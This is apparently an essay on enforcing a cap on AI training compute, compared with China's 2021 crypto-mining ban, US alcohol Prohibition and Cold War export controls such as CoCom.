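The case that governments could enforce a cap rests on the size and cost of the largest runs. Few organisations can spend $3 billion on 100,000 chips, and fewer still can hide a building that draws 130 megawatts. A handful of companies make the chips and the equipment used to manufacture them. Governments would also have far better information than BIS has now, because they could inspect chips in their own countries under their own laws instead of asking foreign resellers where the chips went. A violator that hid its cluster would still have to keep hundreds of skilled people quiet.

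Data centres may be harder to find under a cap than they are today, however. Companies now announce large clusters to impress investors and customers, and they have no legal reason to hide them. A cap would give them a reason and would also make cheating more valuable. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but warn that this may change as governments recognise what is at stake. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how operators of another power-hungry kind of computing reacted when it became illegal.

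Withdrawal is a risk as well as secrecy. A country could keep 100,000 chips in declared data centres, obey the treaty for years and then withdraw. Its chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days, which leaves other governments little time to respond. Destroying the chips would remove that danger but also end the permitted uses that make the treaty easier to accept.

Neither government that would run the treaty has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development an attempt to curb China's progress. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

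The political revolt could also come from people who want stricter rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that anger at disruption caused by AI will produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They want the government to fund verification technology now, so that a carefully designed limit is available if it becomes necessary. Polls suggest that opposition to data centres is already widespread, though few have covered a compute cap.

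### Start-ups and open models

Some founders think the proposed limits would protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's November plan, arguing that established developers can afford many lawyers and would write the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complained that Amodei had much to say about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. The American Conservative argues that costly regulation would crush new companies, and describes open models as perhaps the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

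The complaint about cost is weak against the present thresholds. A start-up that never spends millions of dollars on a single training run will not reach 10^25 FLOP, and the heaviest state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint is much stronger against a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups could afford. The MIRI draft would bar them from training such a model but let established companies keep selling larger ones trained before the treaty, which would preserve the incumbents' lead by law.

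Developers of open models also object that they cannot fully control a model once they release it. They publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. If a model does pose systemic risk, its developer has to manage the risks even though strangers can alter the model. If the Commission orders a withdrawal, the developer can take down its own copy but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

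The MIRI draft accepts that people will keep using such copies and tries to stop only modifications that use more than 10^23 FLOP. By its own arithmetic, 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about ten weeks, and the owner of a cluster that small would not have to declare it.

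## China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has been looking for hidden cryptocurrency mines since 2021, while no government has yet had to search its territory for hidden AI training. China had advantages that BIS lacks abroad. State companies run the power grid and the main telecoms networks, and every site was on Chinese soil. Five years later, China still seems to have the third-largest share of the world's Bitcoin mining.

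Cryptocurrency miners use computers to guess a number that solves a mathematical puzzle. The first miner to find one adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins as a reward.

In 2021 each Bitcoin block earned its miner 6.25 coins, and miners found about 144 blocks a day. At an assumed price of $45,000 per bitcoin, they shared about $40 million a day. A miner's share depends on its hashrate, which is the number of guesses it makes per second. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners gathered where power was cheap, near coal plants in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang and dams in Sichuan. Some local governments offered them tax breaks and discounted electricity to attract jobs. By April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's hashrate.

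### What the government prohibited

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The committee set no detailed rules, so provinces began closing mines under their own orders.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and ten other bodies published the national rules in a notice on 24 September. The notice banned new mines, barred power companies from supplying miners and cut off public financial support, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The NDRC said it acted because mining used a lot of energy, produced high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy. CoinDesk (2021) reported that existing mines had some time to close. A separate notice from the central bank and other agencies covered trading.

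The mining notice did not make mining a crime in itself, but Chinese courts began to treat mining contracts as void because they harmed the public interest. A Beijing court rejected a company's claim for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost to power cuts. A miner who sued a dishonest partner could lose the mine as well as the case. After another case, a court reported the mines involved to the authorities in Sichuan, who had them demolished.

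### Closing the large mines

Inner Mongolia was under pressure to cut its energy use and acted early against cryptocurrency mining. In May 2021 it opened a hotline for reports of mining. Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) reports that it also proposed to revoke the telecoms licences of internet companies that mined. Forkast's *Inner Mongolia takes steppes to tighten crypto mining ban* describes further proposals to stop power plants and industrial parks from supplying miners with electricity or premises. These measures put pressure on landlords and suppliers, who had other customers and more to lose than the miners.

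Sichuan followed in June, though its mines ran largely on hydropower. Huang's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that its officials had identified 26 suspected mines. They told state power utilities to inspect their customers, cut off any mines and report back within a week, according to Tech Newsday's *China Shuts Down Cryptocurrency Mine In Sichuan* (2021). The order, as translated in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown* (2021), also required local governments to search for mines and barred them from approving new ones.

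Electricity records are an effective way to find large mines. A mine draws nearly the same power day and night, and a utility can compare that with the customer's declared business. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021 that could have used 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, according to *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, an article on the state-run news site Huanqiu. That is an average of about 17 megawatts per project, somewhat more than a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need. Some mines posed as cloud-computing or data centres, which also use a lot of power at night. An inspector who got inside could easily tell the difference, because specialised Bitcoin machines can only mine.

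The September notice raised the price of electricity by at least 0.30 yuan per kWh for mines awaiting closure. Inner Mongolia added 1 yuan and Sichuan added 2 yuan. With bitcoin at $45,000, an efficient machine of the time earned about $0.41 (2.65 yuan) per kWh. The table uses an ordinary business price of 0.70 yuan per kWh and excludes the cost of the machine.

| Surcharge per kWh | Total price | Left for the miner |
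|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 yuan | 1.95 yuan |
| National minimum, 0.30 yuan | 1.00 yuan | 1.65 yuan |
| Inner Mongolia, 1 yuan | 1.70 yuan | 0.95 yuan |
| Sichuan, 2 yuan | 2.70 yuan | −0.05 yuan |

Only Sichuan's surcharge would have removed the whole margin, though an old machine that used three times as much electricity for the same work would have lost money even at the national minimum surcharge. But a miner paid the surcharge only if the utility knew he was mining. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November the NDRC was still considering higher prices for people who mined on household electricity rates.

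### Finding the small ones

To find smaller miners, provinces searched internet traffic, since a mining machine has to stay in contact with other computers on the network. Jiangsu province traced 4,502 internet addresses whose machines used 260,000 kWh a day in total, according to Huanqiu. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle or a single mining machine, which a power company would hardly notice in an office building.

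Many of the miners worked for the state. Forkast reports that officials in neighbouring Zhejiang found 4,699 addresses involved in mining and linked 183 of them to 78 state organisations. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) describes similar findings at public institutions in both provinces. Someone who mines at work keeps the coins while their employer pays for the electricity, so even a very high electricity price would not deter them.

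Zhejiang's teams made surprise inspections of 20 of the 78 organisations and found deliberate mining at 14. Officials concluded that 34 of the 78 had mined deliberately and 32 had mined involuntarily. If those totals include the 20 surprise inspections, officials found deliberate mining at only about a third of the other 58. The teams may have visited the most suspicious organisations, but the others may also have had time to unplug machines or blame malware.

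People caught mining can plausibly blame malware, because criminals do hijack other people's computers to mine. Peking University (2021) told its departments that most of the mining detected on its network came from infected machines. Tracing mining to a network address therefore doesn't show who is responsible. Universities still kept looking for mining; Harbin Engineering University's *虚拟货币“挖矿”行为日常监测与处置规范* (2022) assigned named employees to check traffic logs daily and block connections used for mining.

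Other methods relied on self-reporting. In 2022 Shanghai ordered data-centre operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke it faced higher electricity prices and penalties on their public credit record under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022). A pledge does little to find dishonest operators, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rule.

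The central government also put pressure on local officials, some of whom had recruited the miners. It added the ban on new mines to its assessments of how well local governments saved energy. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and for abuse of power that included helping a mining company. The bribery was serious enough on its own that his sentence is weak evidence of the usual penalty for tolerating a mine.

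### The Cambridge figures

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives China's reported share of global hashrate as about zero in July and August 2021, 22.3% in September and 21.1% in January 2022.

Researchers cannot observe the machines, so they rely on data from mining pools. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards, and the pool can see the internet address from which each miner connects. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools sorted their hashrate by country and sent the researchers only the totals. These pools covered 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the researchers assumed that the rest was spread across countries in the same proportions.

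Miners can defeat this method by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another server abroad, which replaces their address with a foreign one. The Cambridge data regularly show sizeable shares of mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining. Miners normally prefer a nearby server because delays can reduce their rewards, but the ban gave Chinese miners a much stronger reason to hide their location.

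The researchers doubt that the September rebound was real, because nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. In their figures, China's reported hashrate rose by 30 exahashes per second (EH/s, a billion billion guesses a second) between August and September, but the world total rose by only about 16, so the reported total for all other countries fell by about 14. Some of that fall was probably Chinese mining that pools had recorded as foreign in August, which would mean that China's true share in the summer was above zero and its recovery was less sudden than it looks.

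The initial shutdown was real, however. The estimated worldwide hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, less than a third of its level before the ban. Researchers base this estimate on how quickly miners find blocks, so VPN use does not affect it. A one-day estimate is noisy because finding blocks depends on luck, but a fall this large shows that many machines had stopped.

A country's share of global hashrate can also fall while its own hashrate grows. From September to January, China's share fell by about one percentage point, but its hashrate rose from 30 to about 40 EH/s because the whole network was growing.

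### Who kept mining

At the prices assumed earlier, a 22% share of Bitcoin mining was worth about $9 million a day before costs. Small, scattered mines and electricity from outside the main grid helped miners stay hidden, according to the Cambridge researchers. A remote dam may produce more power in the rainy season than its cables can carry, and its owner loses nothing by selling the surplus to a miner. The utility also has no record of electricity that bypasses its meters.

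Local governments had reason to tolerate this trade because mines had brought them jobs and growth. The ban required them to give up these benefits for national energy and climate targets. It is hard to tell how often officials ignored the mining, because neither they nor the miners had reason to publicise it.

Cambridge's published data end in January 2022, so newer estimates come from the industry. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, estimated China's share at 14.1%, or 145 EH/s, for the fourth quarter of 2025 in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts it at 12.2%, or 115 EH/s, for the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States and Russia. These estimates combine pool data with machine sales and the software that miners install, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*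 (2026). Because Cambridge used a different method, the lower estimates do not prove that mining in China has declined since January 2022.

If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, mining at 115 EH/s draws between 2.3 and 3.5 gigawatts, enough to power about two million H100s or more. Miners may be concentrated in Xinjiang. Equipment suppliers told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that brokers were sending large batches of machines there, though there is no public data on where in China the hashrate is located.

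Philpot attributes the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. China's estimated hashrate did fall by about 21% between the two quarters, compared with about 9% worldwide. But bitcoin had also lost half its value, so miners with old machines might have quit even without enforcement.

### What the ban changed

The ban drove out most of the large mines that had operated openly. Their owners could not hide them from the power company, and many moved their machines abroad. Hashrate in the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18% of global hashrate by August 2021, but it soon faced power shortages and began its own crackdown on unregistered miners.

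By December 2021 the worldwide hashrate was almost back to its earlier level, and in February 2022 it set a record. China may still have met part of its aim, since mining abroad does not count towards Chinese energy use. But Alex de Vries and colleagues (2022), whom the Cambridge researchers cite, suggest that mining's move out of China made Bitcoin's carbon footprint worse.

### Whether anyone accepted it

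There appears to be no published survey of whether Chinese miners or the public thought the ban was legitimate. The big companies' departure is poor evidence that they accepted the ban, because a mine without electricity has to close whatever its owner believes. Miners who stayed may have rejected the ban, or accepted it in principle but wanted the money more.

In October 2021, less than a month after the NDRC published the ban, a man in Sichuan bought three mining machines for 62,000 yuan. They didn't work properly, so he asked a court to cancel the sale. The court declared the contract void and ordered a refund. The buyer was evidently not afraid to tell a judge he had bought machines for mining, though he may not have known about the ban.

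Public silence is also poor evidence of support for the ban. Chinese opponents of a central government campaign have no opposition party to vote for and may not answer a survey honestly, whereas Swedes who opposed the 2009 copyright law could say so in elections and surveys. Calls to Inner Mongolia's hotline would not prove support either, since a caller might be bothered by a neighbour's noise or have a grudge against a competitor.

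### Why AI training is harder to scatter

Mining machines can work almost independently, so a thousand machines in a thousand buildings earn about as much as they would together. They can stop when power runs short or an inspector arrives, and lose only the income from those hours. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, describes mines in containers that use about 10 megawatts and run on intermittent power. Chips training a large AI model must exchange a lot of data, and a sudden stop can waste the work done since the last save. A hidden training site is therefore more likely than a hidden mine to need the kind of large, steady power supply that revealed the mines in Inner Mongolia.

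Abandoning an AI site also costs far more than abandoning a mining site. Frances puts the cost of infrastructure at $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8 million to $15 million for AI. An operator caught with a 10-megawatt AI site could lose at least $80 million, so seizure is a stronger deterrent than it was against miners.

Running finished models is easier to spread across many addresses. Jiangsu's average of 2.4 kilowatts per address could power one H100, including its share of the server and cooling, and 16 such addresses would match the largest cluster that people could keep undeclared under the MIRI draft.

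## Alcohol Prohibition in the United States, 1920 to 1933

Americans' opposition to Prohibition is well documented, unlike Chinese public opinion of the mining ban, because Americans could vote against Prohibition, acquit people who broke it and repeal the state laws that supported it. Much of the record is in the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). President Herbert Hoover set up the commission in 1929, and historians usually call it the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman.

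### What stayed legal

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920 and banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting intoxicating liquor as a beverage, but not buying or drinking it. The National Prohibition Act of 1919, or Volstead Act, defined any drink with 0.5% alcohol or more as intoxicating, which ruled out even weak beer. People could keep lawfully acquired liquor at home and serve it to guests, so anyone who could afford to fill a cellar in 1919 had a legal supply for years.

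Another clause let households make "non-intoxicating cider and fruit juices". A federal appeals court held that the 0.5% limit did not apply to these drinks, so a jury would have to decide in each case whether a family's wine was intoxicating. The government never asked the Supreme Court to settle the question and largely left home winemakers alone.

Some uses of alcohol remained legal, and businesses and professionals could get permits for them. Factories used it as a solvent and raw material, pharmacists sold whiskey on prescription, and clergy bought wine for religious services. From 1921, a doctor could prescribe each patient at most a pint of spirits every ten days and write no more than 100 liquor prescriptions in 90 days.

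### How the permits leaked

Each kind of permit gave someone a lawful reason to hold alcohol, but the alcohol was hard to track afterwards. Some druggists bought books of prescription forms that doctors had already signed. Others mixed their permitted whiskey with bootleg liquor so they could sell more than their records showed. The number of drugstores grew faster than the population. Sacramental wine was causing no serious trouble by 1930, according to the Wickersham Commission.

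Industrial alcohol was a much bigger source of illegal liquor. Fewer than 30 companies made it at about 50 plants, and the government kept every outlet under lock and posted an inspector at each plant. These large producers were mostly honest, and the diversion happened further down the supply chain, as it does with chips.

Producers had to denature most industrial alcohol by adding substances that made it unfit to drink. Some industries could not use fully denatured alcohol, so they got permits for milder formulas that a chemist could reverse more easily. A firm with a plausible business could withdraw this alcohol and sell it to bootleggers, who removed the additives. Independent denaturing plants, which bought pure alcohol and were supposed to treat it, had few genuine customers and diverted a great deal of it. Inspectors could trace a sale to the permit holder, but to trace the alcohol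 further they would have had to pry into the business of the permit holder's customers.

Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcement, told a Senate committee in 1926 that industrial alcohol was the main source of bootleg liquor. The government then examined permit holders more carefully and, from 1928, limited how much each plant could produce. Diversion of industrial alcohol to bootleggers fell but did not stop. The Director of Prohibition estimated it at 9 million proof gallons (gallons of spirit at 50% alcohol) for the year to June 1930, and a statistician put it at 15 million. Per head, that is roughly 5% to 8% of the spirits Americans drank before the First World War.

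By then illegal distillers had become the main suppliers. They used corn sugar, which anyone could buy and which fermented cleanly with little smell. Corn sugar output rose sixfold between 1919 and 1929. Honest producers of corn sugar, malt syrup and grapes earned money from illegal drinking, which gave them a reason to oppose stricter enforcement.

Revoking a brewery's permit could backfire by making the brewery harder to inspect. Breweries could lawfully sell "cereal beverage", a beer with less than 0.5% alcohol, which they made by brewing real beer and removing the alcohol. A worker could run a hose from the storage tank and fill the kegs with real beer. Inspectors could enter a brewery at any time while it held a permit. Once the government revoked the permit, they needed a search warrant, which required evidence they could hardly get without going inside.

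### Agents and convictions

The Treasury ran federal enforcement until 1930, when the Justice Department took over. The appropriations in the table include the narcotics unit's share, about 10%, but exclude funding for the customs service and the Coast Guard, which also pursued smugglers.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Enforcement staff | Annual turnover of enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|
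| 1920 | $3.1 million | 1,512 | 16% |
| 1921 | $7.1 million | 1,372 | 96% |
| 1926 | $11.1 million | 2,150 | 50% |
| 1930 | $15.0 million | 2,836 | 23% |

Most Prohibition agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920, and politicians handed out the jobs as favours. Congress put the service under civil-service rules in 1927, and 59% of the staff who took the qualifying examination failed it. Between 1920 and mid-1930 the government dismissed 1,604 of the service's employees, about one in eleven of those appointed, for misconduct such as bribery, extortion and theft. This count includes only those whose misconduct was discovered.

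Federal courts convicted 17,962 people under the Volstead Act in fiscal 1921 and 37,018 in fiscal 1926. Agents must have arrested considerably more people, because judges and court officials threw out many cases that rested on weak evidence or unlawful searches. By 1930 liquor offenders made up more than a third of the long-term inmates in the five main federal prisons.

Agents mostly caught drivers, bartenders and men tending stills, and rarely the people who ran the business, who treated arrests as a routine business expense. A large bootlegging organisation supplied lawyers, paid fines, supported the families of men in prison and rehired the men on release. It also replaced stills as fast as agents destroyed them. Federal and state officers seized at least twelve times as many stills in 1929 as federal officers had in 1913, but the Wickersham Commission thought the number in operation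 had not fallen.

### One boatload in five

Smugglers at sea could make a profit if they landed one boatload in five, so a cargo that got through must have sold for at least five times what it cost to buy and ship. If a smuggler sells his goods for m times their cost and loses the whole cargo when caught, he breaks even when the authorities seize a share of 1 − 1/m of his cargoes. The formula ignores fines and prison.

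| Resale price | Seizure rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × cost (chips, lower estimate) | 33% |
| 2 × cost (chips, upper estimate) | 50% |
| 5 × cost (liquor by sea) | 80% |

By this measure, chip smuggling should be easier to make unprofitable than liquor smuggling was. But BIS has to rely on other governments to stop smuggled chips abroad, such as on a truck in Malaysia, whereas the Coast Guard could stop liquor boats off New Jersey itself.

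Liquor smugglers also used third countries. In the five years to 1929, declared exports of Canadian whisky more than doubled to the British West Indies, more than tripled to British Honduras and almost quadrupled to Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a group of small French islands off Newfoundland. People there could not have drunk all of it, so the diversion was visible in the trade figures, without any inspection of cargo. Canada stopped clearing liquor for export to the United States in July 1930, but its distillers kept increasing production, which outpaced Canadian consumption. The commission suspected that the whisky was still reaching the United States through other countries.

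Better policing in one place often moved the traffic elsewhere. After the federal services coordinated their work at Detroit, declared liquor shipments from the Canadian side fell there and rose by more at other points along the river. At busy ports, inspectors chose one case in ten at random for examination, but dockworkers swapped the cases, so the sample no longer represented the cargo.

### Padlocks, taxes and poison

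Criminal trials were slow and needed a jury's agreement, so prosecutors made heavy use of injunctions. A judge without a jury could declare a bar a public nuisance and close it for up to a year, and officers would padlock the door. This put pressure on landlords, who lost their rent. But the organisations behind these illegal bars, known as speakeasies, opened new ones just as quickly. Officials also found it easier to padlock a small bar than a large hotel with influential owners.

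Prosecutors could use tax law against people who never handled alcohol. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a bootlegger had to file a tax return like anyone else. Investigators could then build a case against a gang leader by showing that he had earned or spent far more than he declared, without connecting him to a particular delivery. Al Capone, the Chicago gang leader, was sentenced to eleven years in prison for tax evasion in 1931. Some taxpayers disliked the method because the government seemed to be licensing bootleggers by taking a share of their income.

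Denaturing, which meant adding poison to industrial alcohol so that people would not drink it, did the most harm to the law's reputation. Manufacturers had long denatured tax-free industrial alcohol with methanol. Bootleggers learned to remove much of the methanol, and around the end of 1926 the Treasury began to require manufacturers to add more. When bootleggers left too much in, drinkers went blind or died. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, publicly held the government responsible. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, answered that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide.

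The poison in industrial alcohol was a poor deterrent, because the bootlegger had his money before the customer fell ill. It also harmed people who had not broken the Volstead Act, since buying and drinking alcohol were legal under it. Wealthy people could generally get pure liquor, while poorer people risked drinking reworked industrial alcohol. This added to a common complaint that the law applied mainly to those without money.

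### How much people drank

Nobody recorded sales of illegal liquor, so economists have to infer consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, including deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and arrests for drunkenness. The method is to estimate how such statistics varied with drinking in years when legal sales were recorded, then use that relationship to estimate drinking during Prohibition.

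Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population has 2 cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people from causes other than alcohol, plus 5 for each gallon of alcohol the average person drinks a year. At two gallons, the rate is 12. If the rate falls to 7 under Prohibition, average consumption must have fallen to (7 − 2) ÷ 5 = 1 gallon. Drinking has halved, although deaths have fallen by only 42%.

Miron and Zwiebel used this kind of inference and estimated that alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to about 60% or 70% over the next several years. Consumption hardly changed immediately after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition level only later.

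Cirrhosis deaths fall quickly when people stop drinking, because a damaged liver partly recovers, but heavy drinking can take decades to cause new ones. Cirrhosis deaths may therefore understate how much drinking rose again in the late 1920s. Poisonous liquor causes more deaths per gallon, so deaths from it can overstate drinking. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strict the police are. The estimates are more credible when these measures agree, because each is prone to different errors.

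There is a good case that Prohibition improved health. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a later expert commission, which concluded that problem drinking, cirrhosis deaths, hospital admissions for alcoholism and arrests for public drunkenness all fell substantially in the early years. The Wickersham Commission, which was not inclined to favor the law's enforcers, also found that most such measures were still well below their old levels in 1929. Even if a law fails as a ban, it may prevent a lot of disease by keeping drinking a third below its former level.

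It is harder to establish whether Prohibition caused the fall. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) notes that cirrhosis was already declining before 1920, perhaps partly because of earlier federal restrictions, and finds that state bans had very little effect on it. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. This is consistent with Miron's work with Zwiebel, because people may have drunk less in the 1920s for reasons other than the ban.

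Miron suggests that demand may not have responded much to price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much. The last possibility is hard to reconcile with prices that the economist Irving Fisher collected to show that the law was working. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same figures to argue that the law failed. The price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half. Beer is bulkier and therefore harder to hide. By the same reasoning, smugglers would favour the newest chips, which pack more computing power into each box.

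### States and juries withdraw

The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it, but did not require any state to do so. Before 1920, 33 states had their own bans, and 12 more passed them afterwards. The federal enforcement service was far too small to police local bars, so it depended on state and city officers.

New York's legislature repealed the state's Prohibition enforcement law in 1923. Selling liquor there remained a federal crime, but local police no longer had a state liquor law to enforce. Nevada was also left without an enforcement law that year, after a court struck down the one meant to replace its earlier law. Montana followed in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930. Many states that kept their laws left most enforcement to federal agents.

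People rejected the law for different reasons. Many had supported the amendment to close the saloons, which brewers often controlled and which had a reputation for drunkenness and corrupt politics. They had not expected the government to forbid a glass of beer at home. City voters felt that rural legislators were imposing their way of life on them, and doctors resented Congress telling them what to prescribe. As early as September 1921, *The Prohibition Issue*, an article in a British journal, reported the claim that Americans were disregarding a law "they had no voice in passing", but also noted that candidates who favoured Prohibition kept winning elections.

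The way officials enforced the law turned other people against it. Agents searched homes without good reason and sometimes shot and killed people, and some supporters of Prohibition publicly defended the killings. Corruption was visible in many cities, where bootleggers paid police and politicians for protection. Some people who had accepted Prohibition out of respect for the Constitution stopped accepting it after seeing this conduct.

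Some juries refused to convict, including in widely reported trials of well-known nightclub owners, and jurors often distrusted the agents who testified. But there is little evidence that juries caused most of enforcement's failure, because few cases reached them. More than eight-ninths of federal liquor convictions in fiscal 1930 came from guilty pleas. With thousands of cases waiting, prosecutors in the busiest cities offered light penalties in exchange for a plea. A defendant who thought a jury would acquit him could demand a better offer, so juries may also have influenced many cases that ended in pleas.

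St. Louis courts were lenient after conviction. Of 670 liquor prosecutions under Missouri law in 1926, 476 ended in a guilty plea and 10 in a conviction at trial. The courts suspended nearly all the fines, so most of those convicted paid nothing. Only 30 sentences took effect, and four people went to jail. The judges may have disliked the law, feared the voters or wanted to clear their dockets.

### Harsher penalties, then repeal

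Congress responded with the Jones Act of March 1929. For a first offence of making or selling liquor, it raised the maximum prison term from six months to five years and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000. Courts were supposed to reserve the heavier sentences for commercial offenders.

Congress did not give the courts enough capacity to use these penalties. In fiscal 1930, 41% of federal liquor convictions led to some imprisonment, but in three crowded urban districts only 4% to 6% did. If a district jailed 5% of convicted offenders for the full five years each, the average sentence per conviction would still be only three months. That fits the research on street crime, which found that longer sentences deter much less than a higher chance of being caught.

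Both sides of the repeal debate could find support in the Wickersham Commission's report, delivered in January 1931. It described corrupt agents, overloaded courts and states that had stopped trying to enforce Prohibition, yet most of the commission's members opposed repeal. EBSCO summarises its advice as spending more federal money and reorganising the agencies. The White House first released a summary that stressed the opposition to repeal, and Hoover (1931) acknowledged that the members held different views.

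Hoover lost the 1932 election to Franklin Roosevelt, whose party had promised repeal. Congress legalised weak beer in the spring of 1933, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition that December.

### Why enforcement was weak

The commission's evidence on individual states allows a rough test of whether enforcement failed only because people rejected the law. If so, enforcement should have worked where people supported the law.

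| State | Acceptance | State enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Strong support for the ban since 1914 | Own agency, well funded | Drunkenness arrests in Richmond up by more than a third in five years |
| Kansas | Strong, with a ban for over 50 years | Strict law, special attorneys | Fairly normal in most counties, poor in some cities and mining areas |
| Missouri | Rural support, weak in the cities | State law, rarely punished in St. Louis | 30 of 670 prosecutions there led to a sentence carried out |
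| Maryland | Governor hostile | No state law | City detectives still helped federal agents |

Virginia is the best evidence that public acceptance was not enough to stop the liquor trade. The state had public support, honest effort and full cooperation between state and federal officers, yet the supply of liquor in its cities still grew. Evidence from Kansas suggests that acceptance helped, but the counties with little bootlegging also had fewer customers and so attracted fewer bootleggers, which means the effect of public support cannot be separated from the effect of market size.

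A lack of money limited enforcement everywhere. One state police chief thought that reasonable enforcement would take 1,000 federal agents in his state alone, more than a third of the national force. If all 48 states had needed that many, salaries would have cost at least $110 million a year, over seven times the entire 1930 appropriation. Congress passed the Jones Act but never came close to providing such a sum. Legislators could vote for a longer maximum sentence without spending much, while agents and courts would have had to come out of the budget.

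Federalism allowed public rejection of Prohibition to weaken its enforcement. New York's legislature could withdraw most of the officers enforcing the law there, whereas officers in a single national police force would still have had orders to enforce it, even if New Yorkers disliked it. Maryland shows that officers can still cooperate under a hostile state government, but their cooperation then depends on personal goodwill.

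The Depression began in late 1929, six years after New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law and three years after Andrews described the trade in diverted alcohol, so it came too late to have caused any of this. But it helps to explain the timing of national repeal. In 1928, before the Depression, voters had elected Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who had signed New York's repeal as governor.

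*Alcohol as cultural asset* argues that Prohibition ended because of the economic crisis and the wish to tax alcohol, not because of illegal trade. It describes a choice between introducing an income tax and legalising drink, which cannot be right because the federal income tax dated from 1913. Still, the revenue argument was strong, because income tax receipts collapsed in the Depression and liquor had supplied more than a quarter of federal revenue for many years before the ban. Legal sales would also create jobs.

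I think the profits and the small federal force explain why evasion began on such a scale, and the public's rejection of Prohibition explains why so many states and courts did little about it. The Depression then turned enough of the remaining supporters against Prohibition to repeal the Eighteenth Amendment. Repeal was unusually difficult because 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

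## Western export controls in the Cold War: the Siberian pipeline and Toshiba-Kongsberg

The United States depended on allied governments when it tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union, just as federal Prohibition agents had depended on the states. In 1982 several of these governments told their companies to ignore an American rule. Meanwhile, two manufacturers, one in Japan and one in Norway, were secretly breaking a rule that their own governments accepted.

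### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and lasted until 1994. By the mid-1980s it consisted of Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to withhold from the Soviet bloc. To make an exception for the more sensitive items, a government needed the consent of all the others.

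*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". No treaty bound its members, and it could not punish them. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Each government wrote CoCom's lists into its own law, licensed its exporters and used its own customs officers and police to catch violators.

Each government also decided which sales to bring to CoCom, so an exporter could lose a sale by following the procedure. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because France offered similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. France had exported its machines without asking the committee but never admitted it, and CoCom rejected the American request.

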